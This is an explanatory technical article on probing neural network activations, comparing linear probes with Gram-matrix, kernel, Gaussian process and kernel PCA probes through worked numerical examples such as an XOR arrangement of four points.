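# Probing neural networks through pairwise similarities: what kernels and random features add to linear probes

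## Linear probes, Gram matrices and the claim that similarities reveal more

Probing tests what information a neural network holds partway through its processing. A researcher runs inputs through a trained network, records the numbers the network computes at one layer, and fits a small separate model, the probe, to predict some property of each input from those numbers. The property might be a word's part of speech, the object in a photograph or the truth of a sentence. If the probe predicts well on inputs that weren't used to fit it, the recorded numbers carry information about the property.

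Many probes are linear, which means they compute a weighted sum of a network's activations for one input at a time. Some researchers argue that this is too narrow and that a probe should work on a Gram matrix, a table of similarities between inputs, because it may reveal relations between inputs that a linear probe misses. Their argument borrows from kernel methods, a family of statistical techniques that handle data only through pairwise similarities.

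### Activations and linear probes

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at some layer for one input. In Llama-3-8B, Meta's 2024 language model, each layer produces 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). The activations for N inputs form the rows of an N × d matrix H, where d is the length of each vector and row hᵢ is the activation for input i.

A linear probe has a weight vector w, with one entry per coordinate, and a constant b. Its score for input i is hᵢ·w + b, and Hw + b gives all N scores. If three inputs have the activations h₁ = (1, 0), h₂ = (1, 1) and h₃ = (0, 2), then with w = (2, −1) and b = 0 their scores are 2, 1 and −2. A probe that predicts "yes" for positive scores therefore predicts "yes" for the first two inputs and "no" for the third. For a numerical property, the score is the prediction. For a property with several possible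 values, the probe has a weight vector for each value, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares linear probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Training a probe changes only w and b, not the network. It minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the right answer. This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Accuracy on the training inputs is weak evidence, because if d is at least N and the rows are linearly independent, some w will fit any set of labels, even random ones. Probes are therefore judged on held-out inputs, and a property that a linear probe can predict accurately on them is called *linearly decodable*. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the paper's probes for the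 object class had a validation error of 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe an example from language models in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart from the activations. With some preprocessing, it reached 94% accuracy on test statements at layer 12. The middle layers gave the best results. Keller and Eisenmann write that in later layers, the information either disappears or takes a form that a linear classifier can no longer separate. A linear probe gives the same poor score in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

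Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, found the same loose interpretation of probe accuracy across the field. Researchers have taken low accuracy to mean that a property is missing from the activations, or that it is present but unusable. High accuracy is also easy to overinterpret, because it shows that the activations correlate with the property, not whether the network uses it.

### Gram matrices, kernels and feature maps

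The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It is large when the vectors are long and point the same way, and zero when they are perpendicular. A Gram matrix K lists the similarity of every row to every other row and to itself. With ordinary inner products, K = HHᵀ, where Hᵀ is H with rows and columns exchanged. For the three activations above:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
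|---|---|---|---|
| **h₁** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **h₂** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **h₃** | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The diagonal entries of K are the squared lengths of the activation vectors. The squared distance between activation vectors i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, which for h₁ and h₃ is 1 + 4 − 0 = 5. The size of K depends on the number of inputs, not on the dimension of the activations, so ten thousand inputs give a table of a hundred million entries.

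Other similarity measures can replace the inner product. *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) defines a kernel as a function k that can be written as k(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩, the inner product of the inputs after a transformation Φ, called the feature map. If Φ leaves the inputs unchanged, k is the linear kernel and K = HHᵀ as before.

The squared inner product is also a kernel. For vectors with two coordinates, its feature map is Φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). This maps h₂ to (1, √2, 1) and h₃ to (0, 0, 4), whose inner product is 4, the square of the 2 in the table. Computing the kernel directly gives the same result without calculating the three new coordinates. This shortcut matters most for the Gaussian or RBF kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), whose feature map has infinitely many coordinates. Its value is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance,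 at a rate set by σ. With σ = 1, the similarity is 0.61 for h₁ and h₂, 0.37 for h₂ and h₃, and 0.08 for h₁ and h₃.

### The claim

A probe on a Gram matrix computes a weighted sum of the matrix's columns. With one weight aⱼ per column, the score for input i is the sum over j of aⱼKᵢⱼ. In the example, the weights (1, 0, −1) score each input by its similarity to h₁ minus its similarity to h₃, which gives 1, −1 and −4.

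Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026) make the best-known recent argument for such probes in *What Linear Probes Miss*. They apply the probes to the rows of weight matrices, which contain a network's learned parameters, rather than to activations. They write that probing a weight matrix X through XXᵀ yields information that a first-order probe "cannot access since it treats each row independently".

Applied to activations, the strongest version of the argument is that a probe on K may detect what a first-order probe cannot. Once training has fixed w, the score hᵢ·w + b depends only on row i of H. A single score therefore can't show that two inputs have almost the same activation, or that a hundred of them form a tight cluster, because these facts involve several rows together. K has an entry for every pair of rows, so a probe on K starts from quantities that a first-order probe never computes.

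Other work also treats similarities as the essential content of a representation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) characterise a network's representation by its kernel, on the grounds that kernels capture the relative structure of the data, and then ask whether different networks arrive at the same kernel. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) describes each data point by its similarities to a chosen set of anchor points, which amounts to keeping a few columns of a Gram matrix. Both papers were concerned with making representations comparable between networks, and neither was meant to show that similarities make a hidden property readable within a single network.

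Heo and colleagues also appeal to two older techniques, kernel PCA and random features. Kernel PCA finds the main directions of variation in a centred kernel matrix, and these directions can be nonlinear in the original inputs. Random features are randomly drawn transformations whose inner products approximate a chosen kernel. Alain and Bengio describe work from 2011 in which Montavon and colleagues applied kernel PCA with an RBF kernel to the layers of image networks, kept a few leading components, and fitted a linear classifier to them. Deeper layers needed fewer components for good accuracy.

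It is doubtful how far this supports a probe on XXᵀ or HHᵀ, because the argument combines a move from single rows to pairs with a move from a linear similarity to a nonlinear one. Montavon and colleagues made both changes, whereas XXᵀ makes only the first because it is a linear kernel. Hofmann and colleagues report that the RBF kernel is *universal*, meaning that weighted sums of RBF similarities can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired. The linear kernel is not universal, and what it can add for single data points can be worked out by algebra alone.

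### Information that is present and information that is easy to read

K contains no information that H lacks, despite talk of what a probe "cannot access". K is a function of H, and by the data-processing inequality, a function of H cannot carry more information about a property than H does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses the inequality in the form I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R)) for any function c, where R is the representation, T is the property, and I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The same holds for a single input, because once the reference points are fixed, its similarities to them are a function of its own activation.

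K can contain less information than the activations themselves. Swapping the two coordinates of every activation in the example gives (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0), with the same inner products. Any rotation or reflection of the whole set leaves HHᵀ unchanged, so K alone does not determine which way the activations pointed.

Computation can change how easily a given kind of probe reads the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file in hexadecimal code. The printout holds at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone standing in front of the lion.

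Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the idea into a measurement. They fix a family V of allowed predictors. H_V(Y | Z) is the smallest average log loss that any member of V can achieve in predicting Y from Z, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the smallest without Z. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

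If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) point out in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that if V contains only linear predictors, it measures linearly usable information. A property encoded in a strongly nonlinear way can then have high total information but little that is linearly usable.

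An activation can determine a label and still contain no linearly usable information about it. Suppose the activation is a single number that is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is "yes" for −1 and 1 and "no" for 0. The number determines the label, so the mutual information is the label's whole entropy, 0.918 bits. A linear score at 0 is always the average of the scores at −1 and 1, so it cannot be lower than both. The best linear predictor therefore ignores the input and always assigns "yes" a probability of two thirds, which leaves 0 bits of linearly usable information. Squaring the number gives 1, 0 and 1, from which a linear predictor can recover all 0.918 bits. Squaring discards the sign and adds no information about the label, but it makes the existing information linearly usable.

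When a probe on K beats a linear probe on H, the extra accuracy must therefore come from information already in H. The linear probe may have been unable to use that information in the form it takes in H, or may have used a limited number of training examples less effectively.

Researchers disagree about whether probing should measure how easily information can be read from a network's activations. Pimentel and colleagues argue that it should estimate total information, and that one should therefore always use the best-performing probe, however complex. Others prefer simple probes, because a complex one may learn to compute the property itself, in which case its success is little evidence that the network had made the property explicit. But Pimentel and colleagues also show that the activations of BERT, a widely studied language model, contain no more information about a sentence's grammar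 than the sentence itself does, and they conclude that the field needs a proper definition of "ease of extraction". The case for Gram matrices also depends on such a definition, because it makes sense only as a claim about ease.

Researchers often look for nonlinearly encoded information by training a more flexible probe alongside the linear one. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for the positions of objects, and took a large gap between the two probes' performance as a sign of nonlinear encoding. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models store the spelling of words, fitted only linear probes at the word's own position. It therefore warns that late layers which seem to add information may partly be making existing information linearly readable.

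### Labels for points, pairs and whole matrices

"Relations between rows" can matter in quite different ways, depending on what carries the label.

In the most common task, each data point has its own label. Pimentel and colleagues give the example of "love", which is a noun in "love is blind" but could be a verb elsewhere. The probe receives the activation for that one token and predicts its part of speech. A dataset of a thousand tokens therefore has a thousand labels. A fair test uses tokens from outside the training set. The probe can use other tokens' activations only as reference points for comparison.

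A label can also apply to a pair of words, as a grammatical relation always does. For example, "love" is the subject in "love is blind" but the direct object in "greed can blind love". A thousand tokens form 499,500 pairs, though most have no direct grammatical link. Testing takes more care with pairs, since a new pair may consist of two tokens that already appeared in other pairs during training. Belinkov describes methods that pass pairwise scores, such as distances between word representations, directly to a parsing algorithm without training a probe.

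Finally, one label can describe an entire matrix. Heo and colleagues take a weight matrix from an image model fine-tuned on 50 of the 100 object classes in a standard dataset, and predict which 50 were used. Each row is a neuron and has no label of its own. Each matrix is one training example, so the probe needs many models. The equivalent for activations would be to predict a single label from all of H, such as which network produced it.

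A Gram matrix may be more useful for predicting labels on pairs of points than labels on single points. The similarity between two rows is close to what a pair label describes, but it describes a single point's position indirectly at most. Heo and colleagues' experiments concern whole matrices, and they leave open what a Gram matrix would add when the task is to tell whether one particular activation came from a true sentence.

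## Gaussian process probes and the linear kernel

When the similarities are inner products, the scores that a probe on the Gram matrix K can give a set of inputs are exactly those that a linear probe can give them. Using K can still change how a probe learns from few examples and how well it estimates its uncertainty. Gaussian process probes, which researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton introduced in 2023, use these uncertainty estimates.

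### A weighted sum of similarities is a linear probe

Let α hold one weight for each column of K = HHᵀ. The scores are then

Kα = (HHᵀ)α = H(Hᵀα) = Hw, where w = Hᵀα.

The vector w is the sum of the activations weighted by α. For example, if h₁ = (1, 0), h₂ = (1, 1) and α = (−1, 1), the rows of K are (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the kernel probe's scores are Kα = (0, 1). The matching linear probe has w = h₂ − h₁ = (0, 1) and gives the two points the same scores, 0 and 1.

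The same holds for inputs outside the training set. The Gram probe represents a new activation h by its similarities to the reference points, and the weighted sum of those similarities is h·w. For example, (0, 2) has similarities of 0 and 2 to the two points above, and both probes give it a score of 2.

Conversely, a Gram probe can reproduce any linear probe's scores on the training inputs. Any w is the sum of a combination of the rows of H and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The remainder adds nothing to the scores Hw, so Kα = Hw for some α. K and H therefore have the same column space, which also matters when researchers compare whole kernels. The Gram probe loses only the remainder, which could affect scores on new inputs, but the training labels carry no information about it. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, also drops the remainder.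 *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) shows that the ridge solution always has the form w = Hᵀα.

A Gram probe can look more powerful than it is because it has so many weights. For 10,000 tokens from Llama-3-8B, it has 10,000 weights, against 4,096 for a linear probe, but the rank of K is at most 4,096. Canatar and Pehlevan make this point about image networks in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. The rank of a layer's kernel can't exceed the layer's width, and regression can't learn any part of a target that lies outside the kernel's range.

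This answers the strongest version of the argument for Gram matrices, at least for labels on single points and a linear kernel. The weighted sum merges the entries of K, one for every pair of inputs, into a single vector w before the probe predicts anything. The identity does not apply to the RBF kernel because RBF scores are linear only in the transformed activations.

### Penalties on w and on α

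Probes that can produce the same scores can still learn different ones from the same data, because a penalty favours some solutions over others. Ridge regression chooses w to minimise ‖y − Hw‖² + λ‖w‖², where y holds the labels and λ sets the penalty's strength. The singular value decomposition breaks H into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value s that measures how far the activations spread along it. If the activations are centred, their variance along a direction is s²/N. For each direction, ridge regression keeps a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the corresponding component of y.

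Now suppose a researcher treats the columns of K as ordinary features and puts the same kind of penalty, λ‖α‖², on their weights. The singular values of K are s², so the fraction becomes s⁴/(s⁴ + λ). Chen, Garcia and colleagues (2009), in *Similarity-based Classification*, describe the general rule. Representing each point by its row of a symmetric similarity matrix S is equivalent to using SSᵀ as the kernel, which squares the eigenvalues. With λ = 1, the two penalties keep the following fractions:

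| Singular value s | Penalty on w | Penalty on α |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The penalty on α favours high-variance directions more strongly than the penalty on w, and retuning λ can't remove the difference. The ratio of the kept part to the discarded part is s²/λ with the penalty on w and s⁴/λ with the penalty on α. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, this ratio differs by a factor of 36 for w and 1,296 for α, whatever the value of λ.

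Most kernel methods don't have this effect, because they penalise αᵀKα instead. Since w = Hᵀα, αᵀKα equals ‖w‖², and Hastie shows that the fit is then ordinary ridge regression. The difference also disappears as λ approaches zero, when both penalties lead to the same minimum-norm solution. Whether a Gram probe with a linear kernel behaves differently from a linear probe therefore depends on which quantity the software penalises.

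The choice of ridge penalty can matter as much as the choice of probe. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes on six language models and six datasets with yes-or-no labels. Using validation data to choose the penalty separately for each model, layer and concept raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a fixed penalty, averaged over the layers. The tuned linear probe reached 81.85%, almost the same as the 81.88% of xRFM, a more elaborate method built on nonlinear kernel machines. On one dataset, Cities, xRFM did better by 1.2 to 3.5 points in all six models, but at each model's best layer the lead was 0.1 points or less. If a Gram probe beats an untuned linear probe, the difference could therefore be due to the penalty.

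Gao and colleagues also rescale every coordinate to the same variance before fitting, so that a few high-variance coordinates don't dominate the choice of penalty. Without rescaling, a penalty on α would make those coordinates dominate even more.

### Why some labels need fewer examples

Favouring high-variance directions helps when the label varies along them and hurts otherwise. In the table, the penalty on α helps when the label lies along the direction with s = 3, because it keeps more of the signal and lets in less noise from the weakest direction. When the label lies along the direction with s = 0.5, the same penalty keeps 6% of the signal instead of 20%.

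Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, worked out how this affects the number of examples needed. They divide the target function into modes, one for each eigenfunction of the kernel. For a linear kernel, the modes correspond to the directions of the singular value decomposition. After P training examples, the average fit has recovered a share

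Pη / (Pη + κ)

of a mode with eigenvalue η, where κ depends on the penalty, the number of examples and all the eigenvalues together. The expression has the same form as the ridge fraction. When regression has recovered 90% of one mode, it has recovered 47% of a mode with a tenth of the eigenvalue and 8% of a mode with a hundredth.

How quickly a probe learns a label therefore depends on how much of the label lies in the leading modes. Canatar and colleagues call this measure cumulative power. They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, with a kernel derived from very wide two-layer networks. The kernel's eigenvalues were similar for telling 0s from 1s and for telling 8s from 9s. But the 0-or-1 label had more of its power in the first few modes, and its error fell faster with more examples, as the formula predicted.

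Canatar and Pehlevan apply the theory to linear probes by treating least-squares probing of a layer as kernel regression with that layer's inner products. In 36 image networks, the agreement between the layer's kernel and the labels grew with depth on both training and test images, so the labels should be easier to learn from few examples in deeper layers. Strong agreement doesn't guarantee that the network itself generalises well. One network had almost perfect agreement on the training images in its last two layers, but its test accuracy was only 75.2%.

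Researchers can measure alignment before training a probe. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) uses the quantity ēᵀK_c ē / (‖ē‖² tr K), where K_c is the centred Gram matrix and ē is a centred vector with one value per input, in this case the network's error. The quantity is high when ē lies along the leading directions of K. The Gram matrix can therefore show whether a linear probe is likely to need ten examples or ten thousand.

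The same kind of linear probe can need far fewer examples on one representation than on another. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) fitted linear probes for geometric information to several networks that model molecules. A probe on PaiNN explained 29.6% of the variance after 50 examples, while a probe on SchNet explained 26.2% after 2,000. The result doesn't show that eigenvalues caused the difference.

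### A distribution over linear probes

Gaussian process probes use pairwise similarities to estimate uncertainty. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, begin with the problem that an ordinary probe can give the same output, such as a probability of 0.6, for two different kinds of uncertainty. About 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, because the category is fuzzy. Someone who has seen a single olive in a martini glass, and heard it called a "blicket", might also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but because they have seen too few examples.

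A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution, and a kernel gives their covariances, so similar points tend to have similar values. Labelled examples narrow the distribution through a formula that uses their Gram matrix.

Wang and colleagues use a distribution over classifiers, which are functions g that map an activation a to the probability of a "yes". Before the probe has any labels, g(a) follows a Beta(ε, ε) distribution at every a. With ε below 1, most of the probability lies near 0 and 1, which suits clear-cut concepts. With ε = 1, all values are equally likely, and with ε above 1, values concentrate around 0.5. Each "yes" example adds a fixed amount to the first parameter at that point, and each "no" example adds it to the second. The experiments use ε = 0.1 and add 5 per example.

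To spread this information to other points, the method represents the Beta variable as t₁/(t₁ + t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are independent gamma variables, and approximates log t₁ and log t₂ with Gaussian processes. The two processes have the same prior mean and kernel, so the means cancel in their difference f, and g = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). The approximation matches the Beta distribution only if the variance k(a, a) equals v = log(1/ε + 1) for every activation a, regardless of its length.

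The authors meet this condition with what they call a cosine kernel. The formula as printed divides by √(‖a‖ + 1)·√(‖a′‖ + 1) and appears to lack a square, because it gives k(a, a) = v(‖a‖² + 1)/(‖a‖ + 1). For an activation of length 3, that is 2.5v. The form that satisfies the condition is

k(a, a′) = v (a·a′ + 1) / (√(‖a‖² + 1) · √(‖a′‖² + 1)).

This is v times the cosine of the angle between the vectors (a, 1) and (a′, 1), which matches the paper's description of the kernel. The extra 1 has the same role as the constant b in a linear probe.

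The effect of a single "yes" example can be calculated from the paper's formulas with its experimental settings. The results depend only on the cosine between the example and the new input:

| Cosine | Average probability of "yes" | Variance of f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 3.9 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.8 |

As the new input becomes less similar to the example, the average returns to 0.5 and the variance returns to its starting value.

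The cosine kernel is a linear kernel on rescaled activations. Its feature map is ψ(a) = √v·(a, 1)/√(‖a‖² + 1), and Wang and colleagues point out that using the kernel is equivalent to drawing random weights W for a linear function W·ψ(a). Dividing by a positive length doesn't change the sign of that function, so each classifier drawn from the distribution has a flat boundary between "yes" and "no" in the original activation space, as a linear probe does. The average classifier, which predicts "yes" when its probability is above 0.5, also has a flat boundary. The rescaling does affect how confident the predictions are.

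Hastie notes that in ordinary regression, if the weights have a normal prior with variance τ² and the labels have noise variance σ², the posterior mean is exactly the ridge solution with λ = σ²/τ². The posterior also gives a variance, which ridge regression alone does not. Along a direction with singular value s, the posterior variance is the prior variance times λ/(s² + λ). Ridge regression shrinks the fit along that direction by the same fraction, so the probe is most uncertain in the directions where the fit shrinks most.

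For each input, Wang and colleagues report the average probability, or *judged probability*, and two measures of uncertainty. *Episteme* is the negative entropy of the distribution of g(a), and it rises as examples narrow that distribution. *Alea* is the entropy that the label would still have if g(a) were known, averaged over the distribution. It measures fuzziness and can't exceed 0.69, the entropy of a fair coin. The probe gave a judged probability of 57% that the olive is a fruit, with an episteme of 2.3 and an alea of 0.63. It gave 91% that the olive is a blicket, but with an episteme of only 0.49. The probe had almost no evidence about blickets, although the judged probability alone would suggest that it had good evidence.

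### Tests on 3D Shapes

The main experiments use 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images of one object in a simple room. The images vary in the colours of the floor, wall and object, and in the object's size, shape and orientation. Wang and colleagues trained one image network on combinations of colour, size and shape, a second on size and shape only, and a third on colour only. They then probed each network for warm or cool colours and, separately, for size and shape.

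The Gaussian process probe and an ordinary linear probe performed about equally well, as the algebra would suggest, since both draw flat boundaries. For colour, both needed as few as 10 examples. Results differed more between networks than between probes. The network trained only on size and shape represented colour well, probably because colour was the only cue that separated the object from its background. The network trained only on colour did poorly on size and shape.

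The experimenters compared the Gaussian process probe with an ensemble of 100 linear probes, each fitted to a random resample of the examples, using deliberately noisy labels. They randomly flipped some "yes" labels to "no", so that each true "yes" kept its label with a probability of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The Gaussian process probe's estimated probabilities correlated better with the true ones at every number of examples. When the true probability was 0.5, the Gaussian process probe's estimates clustered around 0.5 as episteme rose, while the ensemble gave probabilities near 0 or 1 once it had eight or more examples.

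Accuracy did not always reflect this advantage. When only a quarter of the "yes" labels remained, the Gaussian process probe correctly gave most of the images originally labeled "yes" a probability below 0.5. Its accuracy against the original labels was therefore about 50%, lower than the ensemble's, even though it ranked "yes" images above "no" images almost perfectly.

The ensemble's overconfidence may come partly from its members. Gao and colleagues explain that when a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution. Its weights keep growing, and its probabilities move towards 0 and 1. Perfect separation is common with few examples and thousands of coordinates, and resampling the examples doesn't prevent it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that a penalty on a linear probe acts as a Bayesian prior, which can help when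 examples are scarce. Adding a suitable penalty to a linear probe may therefore give some of the benefit seen in these tests.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A probe that measures its epistemic uncertainty could warn users about inputs unlike its training data. Users need such warnings because probes can fail on new datasets. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that probes for detecting false statements by language models did no better than chance on one dataset when their settings were chosen on another.

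Wang and colleagues used the variance of f to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, on 3D Shapes and on ten pairs of animal classes such as dogs and snakes. The method performed about as well as the best specialised method on each task. But all the unfamiliar images were uniform random noise, which is an easy test. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) warns that scores on such tests depend on the kind of unfamiliar data used as well as the quality of the uncertainty measure, so a good result on noise is little evidence of how well the method would detect, for example, photographs of a new animal.

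One weakness of the linear kernel is that the variance falls with the square of the cosine, so an activation that points almost directly away from an example counts as nearly as familiar as one that points towards it. Once the examples cover every direction well, the variance is low everywhere and no input looks unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more broadly that even a perfect measure of uncertainty due to limited data wouldn't solve the detection problem, because that uncertainty shrinks as data accumulates, while unfamiliar inputs still exist.

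### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later work applied Bayesian linear models to larger networks. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) fitted Bayesian linear regressions that predict each layer of a language model from the previous one. They used the results to predict whether the model's answers to multiple-choice questions were correct. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best version scored 0.829 for Qwen3-8B, against 0.650 for the probability the model assigned to its own answer. A sparse linear probe on the raw activations, with no Bayesian step, also scored 0.829, and the two methods differed by less than 0.001 in all four models tested.

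*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of probes that estimate a language model's chance of being wrong, rather than the probe's uncertainty about its own output. Such a probe can be confidently wrong about the language model's uncertainty, so it still needs a measure of its own uncertainty, such as episteme.

A closer successor is *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026), which fits a Bayesian linear classifier to the frozen features of DINOv3, a large image model. It also uses a harder test than random noise, in which a classifier trained on one of two standard photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, has to detect images from the other as unfamiliar. The method detected unfamiliar images better than its competitors, but its accuracy on familiar ones was only 0.001 higher than the next best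 on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 higher on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, its probabilities had the highest (worst) log loss of the three methods compared. As with the 2023 probes, using a distribution over linear classifiers mainly improved the uncertainty estimates and barely changed what the classifier could decode.

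## Four points that no linear probe can separate

Weighted sums of inner products give the same scores as a linear probe, so a Gram matrix can extend what a probe reads only if it uses another measure of similarity. An example with four data points shows how this works. Each point has two coordinates, and its label y is their product:

| Point | x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | −1 | −1 |
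| R | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| S | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The label is 1 when the coordinates agree and −1 when they differ, so it is a version of the logical function "exclusive or" (XOR). *Support Vector Machines and Kernel Machines* (Meila, 2023) uses the same points and labels to introduce kernels to students.

A network could produce this arrangement by storing two yes-or-no properties along perpendicular directions, with 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". A linear probe could then read either property, and also tell whether both are true or whether at least one is. It can fit 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no labelings of the four points, all except y and its negative.

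### Why inner products don't help

Suppose a linear probe gave P and S positive scores and Q and R negative ones. P and S are opposite corners of the square, so the terms w·P and w·S cancel, and the two scores add up to 2b. Q and R are also opposite corners, so their scores add up to 2b as well. The constant b would then have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A linear probe can get at most three of the four points right, and least-squares regression gives every point a score of 0.

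The linear Gram matrix K = HHᵀ for the four points is:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| **Q** | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| **R** | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| **S** | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Using the labels themselves as weights gives Ky = 0. In the first row, for example, 2·1 + (−2)·1 = 0. This follows from the identity Kα = H(Hᵀα), because neither coordinate is correlated with the label and so Hᵀy is zero. No other weights work either, because any weighted sum of the columns of K gives opposite corners opposite scores, while y gives them the same label.

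A person could still work out from this table which points share a label, because the entry is 2 or −2 for two points with the same label and 0 for two points with different labels. The table contains the relation between the rows, as advocates of Gram matrices would expect, but a weighted sum can't use it because the positive and negative entries cancel. Multiplying K by itself, as a matrix, doesn't help, because K(Ky) is still 0.

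### Squaring each similarity

Squaring each entry of K removes the minus signs. The rows for P and S become (4, 0, 0, 4), and the rows for Q and R become (0, 4, 4, 0). Multiplying this new matrix by y gives 4 + 4 = 8 for P and S, and −4 − 4 = −8 for Q and R. The result is 8y, so the same weights that gave zero with K now give each point's label times 8.

The squared inner product (x·x′)² is the polynomial kernel of degree 2. At the four points, its feature map Φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) equals (1, √2·y, 1), where y is the label. A linear probe on Φ(x) with weights (0, 1/√2, 0) therefore outputs y exactly. Meila does much the same without a kernel, by adding x₁x₂ to each point as a third coordinate.

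The squared kernel also loses something. P and S have the same feature map, so a probe can no longer tell them apart or read x₁. LMU's *The Polynomial Kernel*, lecture material from the university in Munich, gives the general rule that (x·x′)ᵈ contains only products of exactly d coordinates, and therefore no linear terms when d is 2. Adding a constant before squaring restores them. The kernel (x·x′ + 1)² has six features for points in two dimensions:

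Φ(x) = (1, √2·x₁, √2·x₂, x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²).

The loss matters in practice because people often assume that a nonlinear probe can read whatever a linear one can. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, point out that the features of a degree-2 kernel do not in general include those of a linear kernel, although they can if every input has a fixed coordinate.

Writing out the products is easier than using a kernel when there are only two coordinates. But a Llama-3-8B activation has 4,096 coordinates, which give about 8.4 million products of degree 2, while computing the kernel takes only one inner product and one squaring for each pair of inputs.

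### Kernel PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Schölkopf, Smola and Müller (1998), in *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem*, showed how to carry it out on the transformed points Φ(x) without computing Φ. Their method relies on the fact that every direction with any variance is a weighted sum of the transformed data points, V = Σ αᵢΦ(xᵢ). Finding V therefore only requires finding N weights, however many coordinates Φ has. The steps are:

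1. Compute the N × N kernel matrix K.
2. Centre it. PCA measures variation around the mean, but the mean of the transformed points may be impossible to compute directly. Subtracting the mean of row i and the mean of column j from each entry Kᵢⱼ, and adding back the mean of the whole matrix, gives the inner products that the centred points would have.
3. Find the eigenvectors α of the centred matrix and their eigenvalues λ, and rescale each α so that λ(α·α) = 1. This gives the direction V a length of 1.
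4. For any input x, old or new, compute the component Σ αᵢk(xᵢ, x), with the similarities centred in the same way.

With a linear kernel, kernel PCA is ordinary PCA. The four points have a mean of zero, so centring changes nothing, and the eigenvalues of K are 4, 4, 0 and 0. The two components with nonzero eigenvalues are the coordinates x₁ and x₂, or a rotation of them. The label y is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, so it doesn't appear in either component.

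Now take the RBF kernel exp(−d²/4), where d is the distance between two points. Neighbouring corners of the square have d² = 4 and a similarity of e⁻¹, or 0.368. Opposite corners have d² = 8 and a similarity of e⁻², or 0.135. The symmetry of the square makes the eigenvectors easy to find. They are a constant, the two coordinates and the product label, and adding up the first row of K with the matching signs gives their eigenvalues before centring:

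- constant: 1 + 0.368 + 0.368 + 0.135 ≈ 1.87
- each coordinate: 1 + 0.368 − 0.368 − 0.135 ≈ 0.86
- product label: 1 − 0.368 − 0.368 + 0.135 ≈ 0.40

The same calculation works for the other kernels:

| Kernel | Constant | Each coordinate | Product label |
|---|---|---|---|
| x·x′ | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| (x·x′)² | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (x·x′ + 1)² | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| exp(−d²/4) | 1.87 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

Centring sets the eigenvalue of the constant to 0 and leaves the others as they are.

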